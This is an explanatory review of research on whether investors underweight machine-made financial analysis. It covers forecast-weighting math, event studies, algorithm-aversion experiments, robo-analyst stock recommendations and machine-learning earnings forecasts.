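# Do investors discount machine-made financial analysis? Evidence from markets

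## How to tell whether investors discount machine analysis

Machine-made financial analysis is any judgment about an investment that software produces with little human revision. It may be a recommendation to buy a share, a forecast of a company's profits, a portfolio for someone's retirement savings, or the daily trades of a whole fund. Some of it comes from fixed rules and statistical models. A growing part comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can also write reports that once needed a human analyst. If investors discount analysis that deserves their trust, they lose returns and the firms that build these systems lose business. Investors also lose money on the software's errors if they rely on it too heavily. Economists and psychologists have studied both possibilities, using experiments on volunteers and records of what investors did with their money.

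Much of the human analysis that machines compete with comes from analysts, who usually work for brokerage firms. They follow a set of companies, forecast earnings and publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell. Their main customers are professionals, although households read the recommendations too. Fund managers invest pooled money for others for a fee. Financial advisers help households decide how much risk to take and which funds to hold. Allocators are institutions, such as pension funds and endowments, whose staff choose which fund managers will invest the institution's money.

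Software now does a version of most of these jobs. A robo-analyst is a firm whose software produces share recommendations with limited human review. A robo-adviser is a service whose software chooses and rebalances a client's portfolio. A hybrid adviser uses software to run the portfolio and a human to talk to the client. A quantitative (or systematic) fund trades on rules or models, while human managers decide a discretionary fund's trades.

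### A benchmark for the right weight

Investors discount machine analysis when they give it less weight than its accuracy warrants, relative to human analysis. A small response to a machine's forecast is not enough to show a discount, because investors are right to ignore a poor forecast. To detect a discount, a researcher needs to know how much weight the analysis deserved.

Take an investor with two forecasts of a share's return over the coming year, m from a program and h from a human analyst. Assume that both are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero, and that the errors are independent, so that the size of one gives no clue to the size of the other. The investor puts weight w on the machine and 1 − w on the human. The blended forecast is w·m + (1 − w)·h, and its error has variance

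w²σₘ² + (1 − w)²σₕ²

where σₘ and σₕ are the standard deviations, or typical spreads, of the two errors. This variance is smallest where wσₘ² = (1 − w)σₕ². Solving for w gives

w* = (1/σₘ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σₕ²)

so each forecast earns weight in proportion to one over its error variance, which statisticians call its precision.

Suppose the machine's errors have a spread of 8% and the human's a spread of 10%. The best weight on the machine's forecast is (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/100), or about 0.61, so an investor who gives it 0.40 is discounting it. This raises the error spread of the blended forecast modestly, from about 6.2% to 6.8%. A weight of 0.40 would be exactly right if the machine's error spread were about 12.2%, so the investor is acting as though the machine's errors were about 50% larger than they are. An observer who does not know the machine's true accuracy cannot tell whether the investor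 is discounting it or has a justified low opinion of it.

The weakest assumption here is that the two forecasts' errors are independent. Programs and analysts read the same company accounts, so their errors are probably correlated. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight on the machine to 0.71. At 0.8 the weight reaches 1, because the human forecast no longer improves the combined forecast. An investor who knows that an analyst is habitually optimistic should subtract that bias before weighting the forecasts.

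Researchers cannot observe w in a market, but the path of the share price over time holds some of the same information. When investors give a good recommendation too little weight, the price moves part of the way on the day of publication and the rest over the following weeks or months, so a late buyer can still profit. When the recommendation held little information, the price barely moves on the day or afterwards. The first pattern is evidence of a discount, and the second suggests that investors judged correctly.

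### Source effects and content effects

A source effect occurs when investors respond differently to an analysis because they know a machine produced it. A content effect occurs when they respond differently because of what the analysis contains or how good it is, regardless of who they believe made it. Algorithm aversion is a source effect in which people are reluctant to rely on an algorithm because it is an algorithm, even when it performs at least as well as a person.

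An experimenter can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice by changing one and leaving the other alone. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 285 American participants rated advice for eight personal-finance scenarios. Each piece of advice came in three styles, those of an AI system, a human expert and an online forum, with the same facts, numbers and recommendation. The experimenters varied the displayed source separately from the style. Participants did not invest on the advice, so the study is limited evidence of what people do with their money.

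A study of market data can measure whether investors discount machine analysis only if the investors know who made the analysis. If a brokerage adds AI-written paragraphs to its reports without disclosing them, any change in readers' response reflects the content or, at most, a suspicion about who wrote it. Even with disclosure, the researcher needs human analysis of similar content for comparison, because machine reports also tend to differ from human ones in timing, length and choice of companies.

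### Measuring the response in markets

The usual method for prices is the event study. Researchers take the day on which a recommendation appears and compare the share's return with the return they would have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (a + b·Rₘ)

A share's abnormal return is R − (a + bRₘ), where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and a and b are estimated from the share's behaviour in an earlier period. If a share with a = 0 and b = 1.2 rises by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is 0.8%. A single abnormal return is weak evidence because other news may have arrived that day, so researchers average over hundreds or thousands of events. This method suits robo-analysts' recommendations because they have a date and a named source.

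An event study reveals how much investors reacted. To learn whether they should have, researchers form a portfolio of the shares that a source recommends, track its returns month by month, and estimate

Rₚ − R_f = α + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + e

where Rₚ is the portfolio's return, R_f is the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, the Fs are known risk factors (the market's return above the safe rate, for instance, or the gap between small and large companies), and e is chance. The intercept α, or alpha, is the average return left over after allowing for those factors. If machine recommendations earn a higher alpha than human ones while prices react less to them, a discount becomes a plausible explanation. The measure has weak points. It depends on which factors the researcher includes, and an alpha calculated before trading costs may be one that no investor could have collected.

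For funds, the evidence lies in where people send their money. Fund flow is the net money that investors add or take out, as a share of the fund's assets:

flow = [Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁(1 + Rₜ)] / Aₜ₋₁

where A is the fund's total assets and R its return over the period. A fund that starts the year with $100 million, earns 5% and ends with $110 million has received $5 million of new money, a flow of 5%. Researchers then estimate flow-performance sensitivity, which is how strongly flows respond to past returns. If one extra percentage point of return last year brings in 0.3 points of extra flow this year, the sensitivity is 0.3. A discount on quantitative funds could show up as lower flows at the same performance. It could also show up as an unequal sensitivity, with investors punishing a model's losses faster than a human manager's.

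Comparing how investors respond to machine and human analysis is misleading when the two have different customers. Difference-in-differences helps when something changes for only one group. Suppose some brokerages adopt an AI tool and trading around their reports then grows by 6%, while trading around other brokerages' reports grows by 4% over the same period. The tool's estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This estimate holds only if trading would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, and a firm that adopts a new tool may well be changing other things at the same time.

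### Other reasons for a weak response

Investors may respond less to a machine's analysis for reasons other than distrust. The analysis may be worse, in which case its alpha will be low and no price drift will follow its recommendations. Or few investors may have seen it. A large brokerage has salespeople who call fund managers with its analysts' views, while a small technology firm may have only a website. The fair comparison for that firm is an equally obscure human research firm.

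Fees and distribution matter at least as much for funds and advisers. Investors keep what is left after fees, so a quantitative fund with a good record may lose investors to a cheaper rival because of its high fee rather than its methods. A fund on the menu of a large pension plan, or one that advisers earn a commission for selling, also collects money that an equally good fund does not. These forces can also hide a discount on machine analysis. A cheap robo-adviser on a bank's own app may gain clients who would prefer a human adviser but do not want to pay for one.

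Legal accountability is harder to classify. Pension trustees owe a duty of care to the people whose money they oversee, and they want someone who can explain losses to the board. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* that a general-purpose AI system lacks a human adviser's credentials, experience and accountability. A trustee may choose the human for accountability while believing that the machine forecasts better. Strictly speaking, that trustee hasn't misjudged the machine's accuracy, but flow data can't distinguish this choice from one made by a trustee who has.

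### The laboratory record

Laboratory experiments remove most of these complications, and their results conflict. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, gave two groups the same stock price forecasts, but told one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. Participants relied less on the forecasts with the statistical label. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how seeing a model perform affects people's willingness to use it. In five studies, participants forecast either the success of business students or the ranking of US states by airline passengers, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate in every study, with humans making 15–29% more error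 on the students and 90–97% more on the airline task. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen the human's results, and 83% of those who saw both had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human. This is a discount because participants would have earned more by choosing the model.

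In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore challenged the by then widely accepted idea that people are averse to algorithms. They measured weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.45 if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 if it was labelled as coming from other people. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the reverse. Logg and colleagues see no real contradiction with the earlier work, since the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues also tended to favour the model, or had no preference, until they saw it err. Given a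 choice between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative was their own estimate. A group of 70 national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave so little weight to advice under either label that lay people with algorithmic advice forecast more accurately than they did.

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues comes closest to the benchmark above. They told some of the 671 participants that the advice came from one person, and the others that it came from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. The right weight is about 0.5 on the person's advice and nearly 1 on the algorithm's. Participants put a weight of 0.24 on the person's and 0.34 on the algorithm's. They favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the right weight for it, so a finding of algorithm appreciation does not rule out a discount.

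Experiments in finance give mixed results. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites Germann and Merkle (2023), whose participants chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, cared mainly about returns, and had no strong preference for either. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, people forecast share prices 30 days ahead and bid for advice from an algorithm, professional analysts or students. They bid most for the algorithm and relied on it as heavily as on the analysts, although its forecasts were the least accurate of the three in the first experiment. Participants still overpaid in a second experiment that gave them repeated, detailed feedback. An earlier stock-forecasting study, *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), found no significant difference between people's reliance on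 good and poor algorithms, and less reliance among participants who knew the task. Choi and colleagues gave 400 South Korean employees one of two AI-generated pension portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious. About 37% of the difference between the portfolios carried over to people's final choices, with no detectable effect on return per unit of risk. Because every participant received AI advice, the experiment cannot show whether human advice would have had more influence. Together, these results suggest that people are poor at matching their reliance to the quality of advice, which can lead them to discount good machine advice and overvalue bad machine advice.

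Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a way to think about why aversion might appear in one setting and not in another. In this model a person's aversion, at a given quality signal, is

[τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)]·(μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

where μ_H and μ_A are the person's beliefs about the average ability of humans and algorithms, c_A and c_H are the dislike the person feels for using each, τ_q is the precision of prior beliefs about quality, and τ_η is the precision of the evidence in front of the person. As the evidence improves, the part that comes from beliefs shrinks towards zero, and the part that comes from taste stays where it is. Applied to markets, this implies that a prejudice about ability should fade as a fund or forecaster builds a record, while plain dislike should not. To test the model, Antoniou had 349 people in the UK judge whether answers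 to economic questions were correct, under a human label, an AI label or no label. There was no sign of aversion, on questions with clear mathematical answers or on questions of judgment. The groups were small, though, with fewer than 70 people under each of the human and AI labels for each type of question. The test of equivalence on the mathematical questions also allowed a gap of up to 1.5 net votes on a scale from −5 to +5, which leaves room for a mild aversion.

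Whether people accept a machine's help is a separate question from whether they keep it. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, invited 1,000 people in the UK to a ten-week investment task with either no help, a robo-adviser's recommendations, or a robo-adviser that invested for them unless they overrode it. The offer of a robo-adviser had no effect on participation, which was close to 80% in every group. By the tenth week, 39% of the unaided investors held only the cash-like asset, against 25% of those with recommendations and 0.4% of those whose robo-adviser invested by default. The automatic version was worth almost £7.50 more to investors than no help, on a starting sum of £50. Part of the gap in cash holdings must be inertia, because the first two groups began in cash and stayed there unless they acted. The experiment compared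 robo-advice with no advice, which is realistic for small savers, so it does not show whether participants would have preferred a human adviser.

### From the laboratory to the market

The results of these experiments may not apply to real investors. Most participants were students or members of online panels playing for a few dollars, and the professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues behaved differently from the other participants. The robo-adviser in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues was designed to give optimal advice, which no commercial service can promise. The age of the experiments also matters, because people who judged a statistical model in 2014 had never used a chatbot.

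Feedback differs even more. A participant who sees 15 forecasts next to 15 true answers quickly learns which forecaster is better, whereas returns are so noisy that an investor may never find out. Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and luck typically moves that margin by 10 points from year to year. It would take about 100 years of returns to distinguish this record from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors. Investors therefore have to rely on their prior beliefs, and in Antoniou's model, mistaken beliefs do the most harm under these conditions.

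Prices and flows also pool people's opinions in different ways. An experiment measures the average participant, but a share price depends heavily on the investors who have the most money and care least where a good idea came from. If most investors ignore a robo-analyst's sound recommendation, a few hedge funds can buy on it until the price has fully adjusted, which hides the others' aversion. Nothing similar corrects flows into funds and advisory services. When clients leave an automated service such as Vanguard's because they are uneasy with a machine, no other investor can profit by taking the opposite side, so aversion may still be visible in flows after it has vanished from prices.

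## Share recommendations issued by robo-analyst firms

*Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) compares the recommendations of human analysts with about 75,000 reports issued from 2003 to 2018 by seven robo-analyst firms, which sell machine-made share recommendations. Share prices barely moved when a robo-analyst firm revised a recommendation. Yet buying the shares these firms rated as buys would have earned far more, before costs, than buying the shares human analysts rated as buys. If investors discount machine analysis, that would explain both results, but several other explanations also fit.

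### How the firms work

The sample included New Constructs, Minkabu, Rapid Ratings and TheStreet.com, according to InvestmentNews' *Robot analysts best humans on investment picks* (2020). New Constructs describes its own process in *Robo-Analyst Technology*. Its software collects company filings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website as they appear. It then finds and labels the important numbers, including those in the footnotes, and uses them to build a financial model of each company. Human analysts check the data and models, and concentrate on new or unusual disclosures. David Trainer, the chief executive, told InvestmentNews that the firm ignores market sentiment and price momentum.

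People remain involved, and Coleman and colleagues define robo-analysts as "human analyst-assisted computer programs". Kenneth Merkley, one of those colleagues, said in i3 Invest's interview *Beating Human Biases with Robo-analysts* that such firms generally keep some human quality-checking. An investor deciding whether to trust one of these reports is judging a fixed method that people designed and still supervise. The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?* pointed out that programs can't use "soft" information, such as what an analyst learns by talking to a company's managers. Trainer disagrees, arguing that computers can read transcripts of such conversations much faster than people can.

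### What they recommended

Robo-analysts gave fewer favourable ratings than people did. LeCompte's review of the January 2020 working paper, *Robo vs. Traditional Analyst Stock Recommendations*, reports that buys made up 32% of robo-analysts' year-end recommendations and sells 24%, compared with 47% and 6% for human analysts. *Man versus Machine* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), the research team's own summary of the paper, compares ratings of the same share and finds robo-analysts 14% less likely to have a buy outstanding and 16% more likely to have a sell. These are almost certainly percentage points, because a 16% increase on the human sell rate of 6% would give only 7%.

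Some of the difference comes from incentives. An investment bank may want business from a company its analyst covers, and the analyst needs access to executives who may not welcome a sell rating. Robo-analyst firms do not underwrite share issues. Coleman and colleagues found them less likely to recommend companies that were potential investment-banking clients. They were also less likely to recommend glamour stocks, which are fashionable and expensive relative to the companies' fundamentals. But conflicts of interest can't explain the whole difference, since robo-analysts were also less optimistic than small independent research firms with no investment-banking business.

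Robo-analysts also issued about one more revision per company a year than human analysts, and they tended to revise after a periodic filing (an annual or quarterly report) rather than after an earnings announcement. A busy analyst can quickly absorb the headline profit in an earnings announcement. A filing can run to more than 200 pages, and people are most likely to skip the footnotes, which a program reads easily.

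### The price reaction and the later returns

In event studies, Coleman and colleagues found no significant short-run price reaction to robo-analysts' revisions. The Irish Times reports that an upgrade by a human analyst raised the share price by around 3%, while one by a robo-analyst raised it by at most about a tenth as much.

They then built one portfolio of the shares that robo-analysts rated as buys and another of those that human analysts rated as buys. They rebalanced both every day and traded one day after each recommendation. They estimated alpha with a three-factor model, which allows for the market's return, company size and the ratio of book value to market value, and a five-factor model, which adds profitability and the rate at which the company invests. The table combines the working paper's results as LeCompte and The Irish Times report them.

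| | Robo-analysts | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise on an upgrade | about 0.3% at best | about 3% |
| Alpha on buys, three factors | 6.9% a year | 1.2% a year |
| Alpha on buys, five factors | 6.4% a year | 1.7% a year |
| Alpha on sells | near zero | near zero |

The published article keeps both main results. It describes the short-run reactions as "weak" and still finds that the robo-analysts' buys did significantly better. The working paper's figures imply a gap in alpha of 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points a year, and a later draft puts it slightly lower, at "between 4 to 5 percentage points". The later draft's figure comes from a page of extracts by New Constructs (2021), which had a commercial interest in the result but gives the full quotation with its page number.

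### Were the buy recommendations better?

A portfolio that buys the day after an upgrade misses the 3% jump if the upgrade came from a human analyst, but misses almost nothing if it came from a robo-analyst. The human analysts' low alpha is therefore partly a result of how quickly investors acted on their advice.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that every new buy rating moves the price as much as the average upgrade and stays in force for T years. Adding back the first-day jump gives the human buys 3/T percentage points a year on top of their alpha, and the robo-analysts' buys 0.3/T. The totals are equal when 2.7/T matches the gap in alpha, at a T of about 0.47 to 0.57, or roughly six to seven months. The robo-analysts' buys contained more information only if ratings last longer than that. The 3% is probably too generous to the human analysts, because they often revise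 just after an earnings announcement and some of the jump may be a response to the earnings. Even so, the alphas alone cannot establish that the machines picked better shares, only that prices were slower to reflect the information in the machines' ratings.

Robo-analysts also benefit from being more selective. If a firm that rates 32% of its shares as buys and one that rates 47% as buys ranked shares equally well, and expected returns followed a bell curve, the first firm's average buy would have an expected return about 1.3 times as far above the mean as the second's. The robo-analysts' alpha was roughly four to six times that of human analysts, so selectivity accounts for only a small part of the gap.

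The choice of risk factors could explain more of the gap. Controlling for profitability and investment cut it by a percentage point, which suggests that the software was partly picking types of shares that already had high average returns. A program that studies accounts and avoids glamour stocks would naturally do this, and adding a sixth or seventh factor might shrink the gap further.

These alphas are before trading costs, and daily rebalancing is expensive. An earlier paper by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, tested a similar strategy on human recommendations, buying the most favoured shares and selling short the least favoured. The strategy earned more than 4% a year before costs, but it required frequent trading with substantial costs, and trading less often reduced the returns. Robo-analysts revise their recommendations more often than human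 analysts, so following them would have required more trades. If an investor replaced the whole portfolio three times a year at a cost of 0.5% each time, the annual return would fall by 1.5 percentage points. This would leave most of the alpha intact, but shares in small companies can cost far more to trade. A mispricing smaller than the cost of trading on it can persist even if every investor has judged the recommendation correctly.

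### The sell recommendations

A discount should be easiest to find in negative recommendations. Profiting from a falling price requires borrowing shares and selling them, which costs money and is sometimes impossible, so prices tend to adjust slowly to bad news. If investors had wrongly ignored the robo-analysts' sell recommendations, those shares should have lagged for months afterwards. Investors lost nothing by ignoring them, since LeCompte reports alphas near zero, and the researchers note in their own summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog that the returns were, if anything, positive.

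Human analysts' sell recommendations did no better in this sample, so the failure is not unique to machines. But it weakens the case that the market was neglecting a generally superior source of advice, because a general aversion to machines would lead investors to neglect good buys and good sells alike, and only the robo-analysts' buys were good. The failure also casts some doubt on the buy result. If shares that the software rated as sells earned positive abnormal returns, the risk model may be missing something that helped robo-analysts' shares in general. The spread between buys and sells, which cancels out any such shared advantage, is then smaller than the 6.4% to 6.9% on the buys alone.

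*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) suggests a possible reason why the machines' sell recommendations failed. Lv used large language models to convert the text of human analysts' reports into numerical form, and found that the text strongly predicted later returns. Most of the predictive power came from reports that were negative in tone but favourable about the company's long-term prospects, which suggests that the market overreacts to bad news about the near future. A program that downgrades a company after poor accounts could easily be making the same mistake. Lv's main result implies that prices do not fully reflect human analysis either, so a slow response to a machine's good buy recommendation is weak evidence of prejudice against machines.

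### Obscurity or aversion

The paper gives three possible reasons for the lack of reaction. The recommendations might be less valuable, few investors might know of the firms, or investors might be averse to algorithms. The returns on the buy recommendations count against the first reason, at least for that half of the ratings. The paper suggests aversion because of laboratory findings such as those of Önkal and colleagues, whose participants relied less on forecasts labeled as statistical. But those participants were shown the forecast and its label, and aversion to a robo-analyst's report can't explain the inaction of investors who never open it.

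Most investors probably never saw the robo-analysts' recommendations. Human analysts had five times as many recommendations outstanding, and their revisions made headlines. InvestmentNews reports that New Constructs charged from about $10 to $15,000 for access and counted quantitative funds among its clients. Managers of such funds are the investors least likely to object to a machine's output, so costs or a shortage of informed buyers probably explain a drift that lasted through 15 years of data better than distaste does. Merkley told i3 Invest that a hedge fund offered the authors jobs after the study came out, which suggests that even professionals had not known about the returns.

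Merkley and coauthors did single out small independent brokers, the natural comparison for little-known firms. But the result Merkley describes in the interview, that robo-analysts were less optimistic and more balanced, doesn't show how prices reacted. Prices would probably react weakly to obscure human firms too, in which case automation would explain little of the weak reaction to robo-analysts. The sample is also limited to robo-analyst firms that the research platform Thomson One had licensed.

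### Evidence since 2018

The study's data end about four years before ChatGPT appeared, and its robo-analysts mostly followed set rules. Investors' attitudes to them may therefore be a poor guide to attitudes to a language model that can write a fluent report. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on later data, so it is unknown whether the gap in alpha persisted after the paper publicised it.

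The closest thing to an update of the academic study comes from a vendor. According to New Constructs' *The Impact of AI On Investing* (2025), a Bloomberg index that uses the firm's earnings data rose 117% over five years, while the S&P 500 rose 81%. That is about 16.8% a year against 12.6%, a gap close to the one in the academic study. But these returns are not adjusted for risk factors, and the index selects companies by the firm's earnings measures rather than its share ratings. A firm is also more likely to advertise an index that did well.

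Tests of language models as stock-pickers have given weaker results. In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) collected 2,845 forecasts by Google's Gemini Deep Research of whether shares in the Nasdaq 100 would rise or fall. The model made them between May and October 2025, before the outcomes were known, so it could not have learned the answers in training. Its accuracy was no better than chance over a week, a month or a quarter. Models have improved since, but an investor who ignored these forecasts in 2025 was right to do so. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three kinds of prompt. Their answers contained financial misconceptions, errors carried from one step to the next, and outdated or invented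 information. The models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them, and they did better with regulatory filings to work from, which is close to how the older robo-analyst firms already operated.

Human analysts have also started using AI. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* describes an AI analyst that forecast share prices better than most human analysts, though its edge shrank as those analysts gained access to alternative data and AI tools. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found in *AI-powered Analysts* that forecast revisions by analysts at brokers with more AI were more informative to the market. If the same has happened to share recommendations, the robo-analysts' advantage on buys has probably narrowed since 2018, regardless of how investors view machine-made analysis.

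## Machine earnings forecasts and the forecasts share prices follow

Robo-analyst firms published their recommendations, so investors could have chosen to ignore them. Other researchers study machine forecasts that nobody published. They train a program on old data, work out what it would have predicted about a company's profits at the time, and compare that with what human analysts predicted. Then they check which forecast share prices followed. If prices moved as though investors believed the analysts where the program would have done better, investors were relying on the less accurate forecast. This doesn't settle whether they were also discounting machines, because they never saw the program's forecasts.

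Most of this work concerns earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares, which analysts forecast for the coming quarters and years. A share is a claim on future profits, so if investors base its price on a forecast that is too high, the price should later fall relative to other shares as the company reports disappointing earnings.

### Measuring analysts' optimism with a machine

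*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compares analysts' earnings forecasts for US shares each month from 1986 to 2019 with those of a random forest, an algorithm that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts companies into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. In the paper's example, the first question is whether a company's past earnings were above about 5 cents a share. If the tree stopped there, it would forecast the average earnings of past companies in each group, which were 6 cents below the line and 73 cents above it. More questions make the groups finer. The researchers averaged 2,000 trees, each up to seven questions deep and built on a random 1% of the data, so that the trees' individual errors would partly cancel.

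The forest's inputs were the company's last reported earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the wider economy, and the analysts' own forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were the most important input, so the forest worked partly by correcting them. Each month the researchers retrained the forest on the most recent year of data, or two years for the two-year forecast, and then made new forecasts from what was public that month. This was meant to keep future information out of the forecasts.

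They measured analysts' bias on each share as

bias = (analysts' forecast − machine's forecast) / share price

Alder Pumps, an invented company, has a share price of $20. Analysts expect it to earn $1.20 a share next year and $2.00 the year after, while the forest predicts $0.40 and $0.60. The bias is 0.80/20 = 0.04 at one year and 1.40/20 = 0.07 at two years. The researchers averaged the bias across whichever horizons were available, which gives 0.055 for Alder. The sample's average for the same two horizons was 0.028, so analysts are unusually optimistic about Alder. If investors are similarly optimistic, the shares are too expensive.

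Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so at longer ones. The table shows the average error (forecast minus actual earnings, in dollars per share) and the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors.

| Horizon | Analysts' average error | Forest's average error | Analysts' mean squared error | Forest's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
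| 2 quarters | 0.053 | −0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| 3 quarters | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| 1 year | 0.154 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| 2 years | 0.384 | −0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The forest removed nearly all of the average optimism but only 2% to 8% of the mean squared error. At the longer horizons, a much simpler correction would have worked as well. Subtracting 38.4 cents from every two-year forecast would have cut the analysts' mean squared error from 2.009 to about 1.86 (2.009 − 0.384²), which is below the forest's. Nobody knew the right deduction in advance, but an investor who routinely lowered analysts' long-range forecasts could have gained much of the benefit without a computer.

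To see which forecast prices followed, the researchers sorted shares into five groups by bias each month and measured each group's return, giving larger companies more weight. The least biased group earned 1.32% a month, while the most biased, which would probably include Alder, lost 0.14%. The gap of 1.46 percentage points is about 17.5 points a year before compounding. After adjusting for the five risk factors used in the robo-analyst study, the gap's alpha was 1.54% a month. Most of the return came in the first few months after the sort. Companies with the most optimistic forecasts also tended to issue more new shares, which suggests that their managers knew the price was high.

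### Information from the future

Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, published in the same journal, attribute the 1.54% alpha to look-ahead bias, meaning that the forecasts used information nobody had at the time. When they removed the bias, the alpha disappeared, and other machine-learning models, alone or in combination, didn't bring it back. Simple linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the machine-learning models, and trading on the linear forecasts was more profitable.

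Look-ahead bias is easy to introduce by accident. A forecast made in June 2004 of a company's 2005 earnings can't be checked until early 2006. If a researcher trains a model on that forecast and its outcome, then uses the model to pick shares in December 2004, the picks rely on information that wasn't available at the time. As a check on their method, van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the machine's forecasts with the earnings that companies went on to report, and the returns were many times larger. They treated this as a sign that their own returns were plausible, but it also implies that even a little future information would be enough to produce impressive returns.

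The 1.46-point gap is therefore no longer good evidence that prices followed analysts when a better forecast was possible. The forest's figures in the table may also overstate its accuracy, since they come from the same exercise. The analysts' average errors don't depend on the machine's forecasts, so the finding that analysts were too optimistic still stands.

### Where machines beat analysts

Campbell, Ham and colleagues tested how much a machine's success depends on its design. In *Expectations Matter* (2026), they tried 3,024 combinations of design choices from earlier research, which took about five years of computing time. They report that 80% of the machine forecasts they evaluated failed to beat analysts. According to Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* (2026), three choices mattered most. The first was to minimise the average absolute error, so that a few companies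 with extreme results did not dominate the training. The second was to test a model's settings on data from later than the training data. The third was to predict how far the analysts would miss and correct for it, instead of forecasting earnings from scratch.

An earlier full version of the study, a chapter of Ham's 2024 dissertation, *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, compares six types of model on forecasts from 1990 to 2020. Without access to analysts' forecasts, none of the models beat analysts on the next quarter's earnings, and only one beat them on earnings two years ahead. With the best design, the machine's two-year forecasts were closer to actual earnings than analysts' by about 6 cents on a $10 share. The advantage was under 1 cent for the largest fifth of companies and about 17 cents for the smallest fifth.

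Zhongjin Lu, one of Ham's coauthors, told Terry College that the only analyst covering a small company has no other analysts' forecasts to check against, while about 20 analysts follow Starbucks. Incentives may matter too, since the dissertation cites research suggesting that brokers give less weight to small companies and distant years when they judge their analysts. If so, part of the machine's advantage comes from forecasts that analysts had little reason to work hard on. The dissertation also cites a conflicting result from de Silva and Thesmar, who found that analysts were more accurate than machines at horizons up to one year and less accurate from two to four years ahead. Ham's best model was more accurate than analysts even for the next quarter, but by so little that the disagreement makes little practical difference.

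Other measures favour the machine more. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that machine forecasts of corporate earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. This figure is for growth, so it can't be compared with Ham's, which is in cents per share. During the 2008 financial crisis, people's forecasts relied too heavily on recent trends. Machine forecasts can also be biased. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) tests computer forecasts of earnings for rationality and finds them nearly unbiased one year ahead but prone to overreact at two years. A researcher who treats a two-year machine forecast as unbiased may therefore attribute some of the machine's error to analysts.

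Share prices are arguably a fairer target than earnings, because managers sometimes adjust reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts. Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang chose prices for the AI analyst in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*. In their summary for IR Impact, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), they describe training it with a combination of machine-learning methods on timely public information, covering company disclosures, industry trends and the state of the economy. The AI analyst's advantage over most human analysts came where information was plentiful and open, such as in long filings full of standard figures. Human analysts did better where forecasting required knowledge of how a business or an industry works, as with companies in financial distress or those whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

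Combining human and machine forecasts worked best. The human forecasts added significant value, and the combination made far fewer extreme errors. This fits the benchmark for blending forecasts given earlier. After alternative data (unconventional sources such as satellite images or card payments) became available, the machine's lead shrank, but only against analysts whose employers had built AI capabilities, so the comparison was by then partly between two machines.

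### A language model as an analyst

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) asked what an ordinary investor could get from a general-purpose language model, rather than from a program built for forecasting like those described so far. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies, along with ten financial statements for each. In plain language, they asked it for the three sentences most useful for predicting earnings and for three financial ratios or trends. They then asked for a forecast of earnings per share for the year ahead, with a level of confidence.

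The model was nearly as accurate as analysts only when it selected the same ratios that analysts emphasise. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with a 16.8% lower forecast error. The overlap was greater for companies that many analysts follow, probably because the model's training data contained more about them. The model also tended to select negative sentences, and its forecasts were less accurate when it did. Lv's results suggest a similar overreaction to bad news in the market.

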